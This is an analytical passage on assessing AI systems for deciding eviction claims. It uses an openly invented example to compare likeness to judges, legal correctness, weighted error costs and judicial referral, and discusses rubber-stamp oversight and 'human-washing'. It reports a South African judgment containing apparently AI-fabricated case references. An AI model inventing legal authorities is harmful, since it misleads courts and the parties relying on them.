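The tests described so far can rank the same systems in different orders, which is easiest to see when every system decides the same cases. The example and figures in this section are invented. A housing court has 1,000 old claims in which a landlord asked it to evict a tenant for unpaid rent. A judge ordered or refused each eviction. A panel of housing lawyers later worked out the correct result of every claim under the statute, without seeing the judges' rulings.

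The judges made 150 errors by the panel's answer key, wrongly evicting 30 tenants and wrongly refusing 120 landlords' claims. In most of the wrongful refusals, they rejected the claim over a trivial mistake in the landlord's notice, such as a misspelt name, which the statute requires courts to ignore.

The court is considering three systems:

- *System A* imitates judges. Its developers trained it on the court's earlier rulings.
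- *System B* applies the statute. It estimates from the file how likely it is that the landlord is entitled to an eviction, and orders one if the probability is above 50%.
- *System C* is the same as B, except that it sends 100 of the claims to a judge.

| | Agreements with the judges | Wrongful evictions | Wrongful refusals | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | – | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| System A | 930 | 10 | 150 | 160 |
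| System B | 840 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| System C | 875 | 10 | 15 | 25 |

### Which claims C sends to a judge

C refers the claims whose answer depends on how bad a wrongful eviction is compared with a wrongful refusal. Suppose a wrongful eviction is *r* times as bad, and the landlord is entitled to an eviction with probability *p*. By the same reasoning as for bail, evicting does less harm on average than refusing when *p* is greater than *r*/(*r* + 1), which is 50% if *r* = 1 and about 91% if *r* = 10.

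C's designers do not know the right value of *r*, but they assume it lies between 1 and 10. For every value in that range, eviction is the better choice above 91% and refusal is the better choice below 50%. The 100 claims in between go to a judge.

B would have ordered an eviction in all 100 of these claims and been right in 70. To test C, the assessor uses the judges' actual rulings on the same claims. The judges ordered 65 evictions, all correctly, and refused 35, of which 30 were correct. They did better than B because they heard the tenants, some of whom had made payments that the file did not record. Referring these claims to judges therefore prevents 30 wrongful evictions and adds 5 wrongful refusals.

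### Likeness and legal correctness

A is the most like human judges, agreeing with them in 93.0% of claims, compared with 87.5% for C and 84.0% for B. C's figure is inflated because judges decided 100 of its claims for it, and these automatically count as agreement. In the other 900, C agreed with the judges 775 times, or 86%. These figures measure only whether a system acts like a judge, so they don't show whether it also thinks like one.

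On legal correctness, the order changes:

- System C: 97.5%
- System B: 95.0%
- Judges: 85.0%
- System A: 84.0%

B's decision differed from the judges' in 160 claims and was correct in 130 of them, so most of the marks it lost for likeness were for correct decisions. A learned from the judges to reject claims over trivial slips, and does so even more often than they do.

The one-point gap between A and the judges could easily be due to chance. They disagreed on 70 claims, and A was right on 30 of them and the judges on 40. A fair coin tossed 70 times often splits that unevenly. The gap between B and C is less likely to be due to chance, since C was right on 30 of the 35 claims on which they differed.

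### The cost of each kind of error

The assessor needs a value for *r* to test whether the systems act rationally. The table counts a wrongful refusal as 1 unit and leaves out the judges' time.

| | *r* = 1 | *r* = 5 | *r* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 150 | 270 | 420 |
| System A | 160 | 200 | 250 |
| System B | 50 | 210 | 410 |
| System C, before the cost of referrals | 25 | 65 | 115 |

A's weighted error total is 10*r* + 150 and B's is 40*r* + 10, so A does better only when *r* exceeds 140/30, or about 4.7. At *r* = 10, A's total is 250 and B's is 410, even though A makes more than three times as many errors, because most of A's errors are wrongful refusals, which carry less weight. A landlords' association would probably argue for a low ratio, which favours B, since a wrongful refusal can mean months without rent. A tenants' group would argue for a high one, which favours A, since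 an evicted tenant can lose a job or a child's school place as well as a home.

A court that chose *r* = 10 would still have little reason to buy A. The vendor of B could raise B's threshold to 91%, so that B refused all 100 borderline claims. B would then make 10 wrongful evictions and 80 wrongful refusals. With each wrongful eviction counted as 10 wrongful refusals, B's weighted error total would be 180, compared with A's 250. An assessor should therefore ask to see a system set up for the court's own objective before rejecting it for its error total.

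C's total at *r* = 10 is 115 units plus whatever the 100 referrals add. This is lower than A's total as long as each referral adds less than (250 − 115)/100 = 1.35 units, including the judge's time and the delay to both parties. That limit is the same at every *r* because A and C make the same number of wrongful evictions. For C's total to be lower than that of B with the higher threshold, each referral must add less than (180 − 115)/100 = 0.65 units.

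### Why C comes closest to Russell's definition

A's objective is to match past rulings. B gives the two errors fixed, equal weights. C is built to be uncertain about the objective. It acts alone only when every weight in its range gives the same answer, and otherwise it refers the case to a person, much as the machine in the off-switch game does.

The resemblance is limited, however, because C is uncertain about only one number. It does not account for whether evicting a family with a newborn is worse than evicting a tenant who has another flat, and it does not learn from the judges' answers. Part of its advantage also comes from the judges' knowledge of missing payments rather than from their view of the objective. Russell's definition also concerns real consequences, and we cannot tell from old files whether fast, cheap rulings would encourage landlords to bring more claims.

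Asking a person helps only if that person decides better than the machine, as in the off-switch game. In the referred claims, the judges were right 95% of the time and B was right 70% of the time. If a judge approves B's proposals without reading the files, the judge's accuracy on these claims falls to 70%. C then makes the same errors as B and costs 410 units plus the referrals, so the court would do better to use B and save the judge's time.

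If the judge approves a random share *q* of the referred claims without reading them, C's cost rises by 295*q*. Even if referrals cost nothing, A has the lower cost once *q* exceeds 135/295, or about 46%. If each referral costs 0.5 units, the threshold falls to about 29%.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a laboratory study of risk scores in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. This gives some reason for optimism, but a drafted ruling may be harder to resist than a score.

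The public may not notice the neglect either. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people about decisions by a human, an algorithm, or a human reviewing an algorithm's recommendation. Adding the human reviewer closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions even when the review was minimal, although the gap closed only partly among Black liberal participants. They call the danger "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate.

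Judges who read the files rejected 35 of B's 100 proposals. If the rejection rate fell to 3 in 100 a year later, B might have improved, the claims might have changed or the judges might have stopped reading. The court can test whether judges are still reading by occasionally including a proposal it knows to be wrong. It could also have judges rule before they see the proposal, as they did for the rulings used in this test.

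Overconfidence would do as much damage as careless approval. If B had put the probability at 95% in the 30 claims where it would have wrongly evicted the tenant, C would not have referred any of them to a judge. C's remaining 10 wrongful evictions are overconfident mistakes, and no judge sees them before they take effect.

### Whether a machine may give the ruling

Whether a machine may evict anyone is a separate question from these figures. A and B decide all 1,000 claims and C decides 900, but the judges of England and Wales would not accept any of the three in that role. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 October 2026, allows AI to support judicial decisions but not to replace them.

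A South African appeal shows that a court's result can be right while the way it reached that result remains in doubt. An acting judge in Johannesburg had ordered that two children stay at their private school while their father pursued an appeal. The judgment contained 11 faulty references, including one to a case that does not exist. In *FJL v TGO* (2026), three judges of the High Court of South Africa upheld the order, and two of them declined to discuss AI. The third, Ingrid Opperman, did not find that the acting judge had used AI. But she wrote that if "the true decision maker was a machine", this would have infringed the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute. She reconsidered the matter using real authorities and reached the same result.

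Opperman also quotes a stricter July 2026 judgment, in which India's Supreme Court held that a decision relying on invented precedents is no decision at all, whether or not they affected the outcome. An assessor using an answer key would mark such a ruling correct if the result was right, and so has to report this kind of defect separately.

Consent can make a larger role for AI acceptable. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, the lawyer Milo (2026) points out that parties to an arbitration can agree to such a role. Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator for low-value construction disputes that need no witnesses. The parties check its summary of their arguments, it drafts an award, and a trained human arbitrator reviews and finalises it. A tenant whose landlord takes them to court has not agreed to a larger role for AI.

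If the law requires a judge to decide every claim, A, B and C all become advisory tools. The assessor then needs to know how judges rule with each tool, which rerunning old claims cannot show. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a suitable kind of experiment with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan. The experiment randomly assigned them to three groups. One received a language-model assistant and training in how to use it, another received the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. This design separates the effect of the assistant from that of the training.

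Districts with more judges from the group trained to use the assistant resolved more cases, about 6.3% more at the median level of exposure, and appeals fell slightly. Appeals would be a weaker measure of quality in an eviction court, because a tenant who has already lost the home and has no lawyer may never appeal. Measuring quality there would also require an expert answer key.

### A checklist for an assessment report

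The last column shows how an assessor might fill in the checklist for C.

| Item | What the report should state | Entry for System C |
|---|---|---|
| Definition used | What the test counts as success, and what it leaves out | Legal correctness and cost of errors. The test does not cover consequences after the ruling. |
| Objective and who set it | The weight of each error, who chose it, and the results at other weights | A wrongful eviction is 1 to 10 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The designers chose this range, and no public body has approved it. |
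| Comparison group | Who or what decided the same cases, and with what information | The court's judges, who also heard the tenants; System A; and System B with thresholds of 50% and 91% |
| Errors by type | The number of each error, who bears it, and whether a person or the machine made it | 10 wrongful evictions, all by the machine; 15 wrongful refusals, 10 by the machine and 5 by judges |
| Who can override | The person responsible, whether they act before the ruling takes effect, and how often they reject the output | A judge in 100 claims, who rejected 35 proposals. In the other 900, nobody before the ruling takes effect. |
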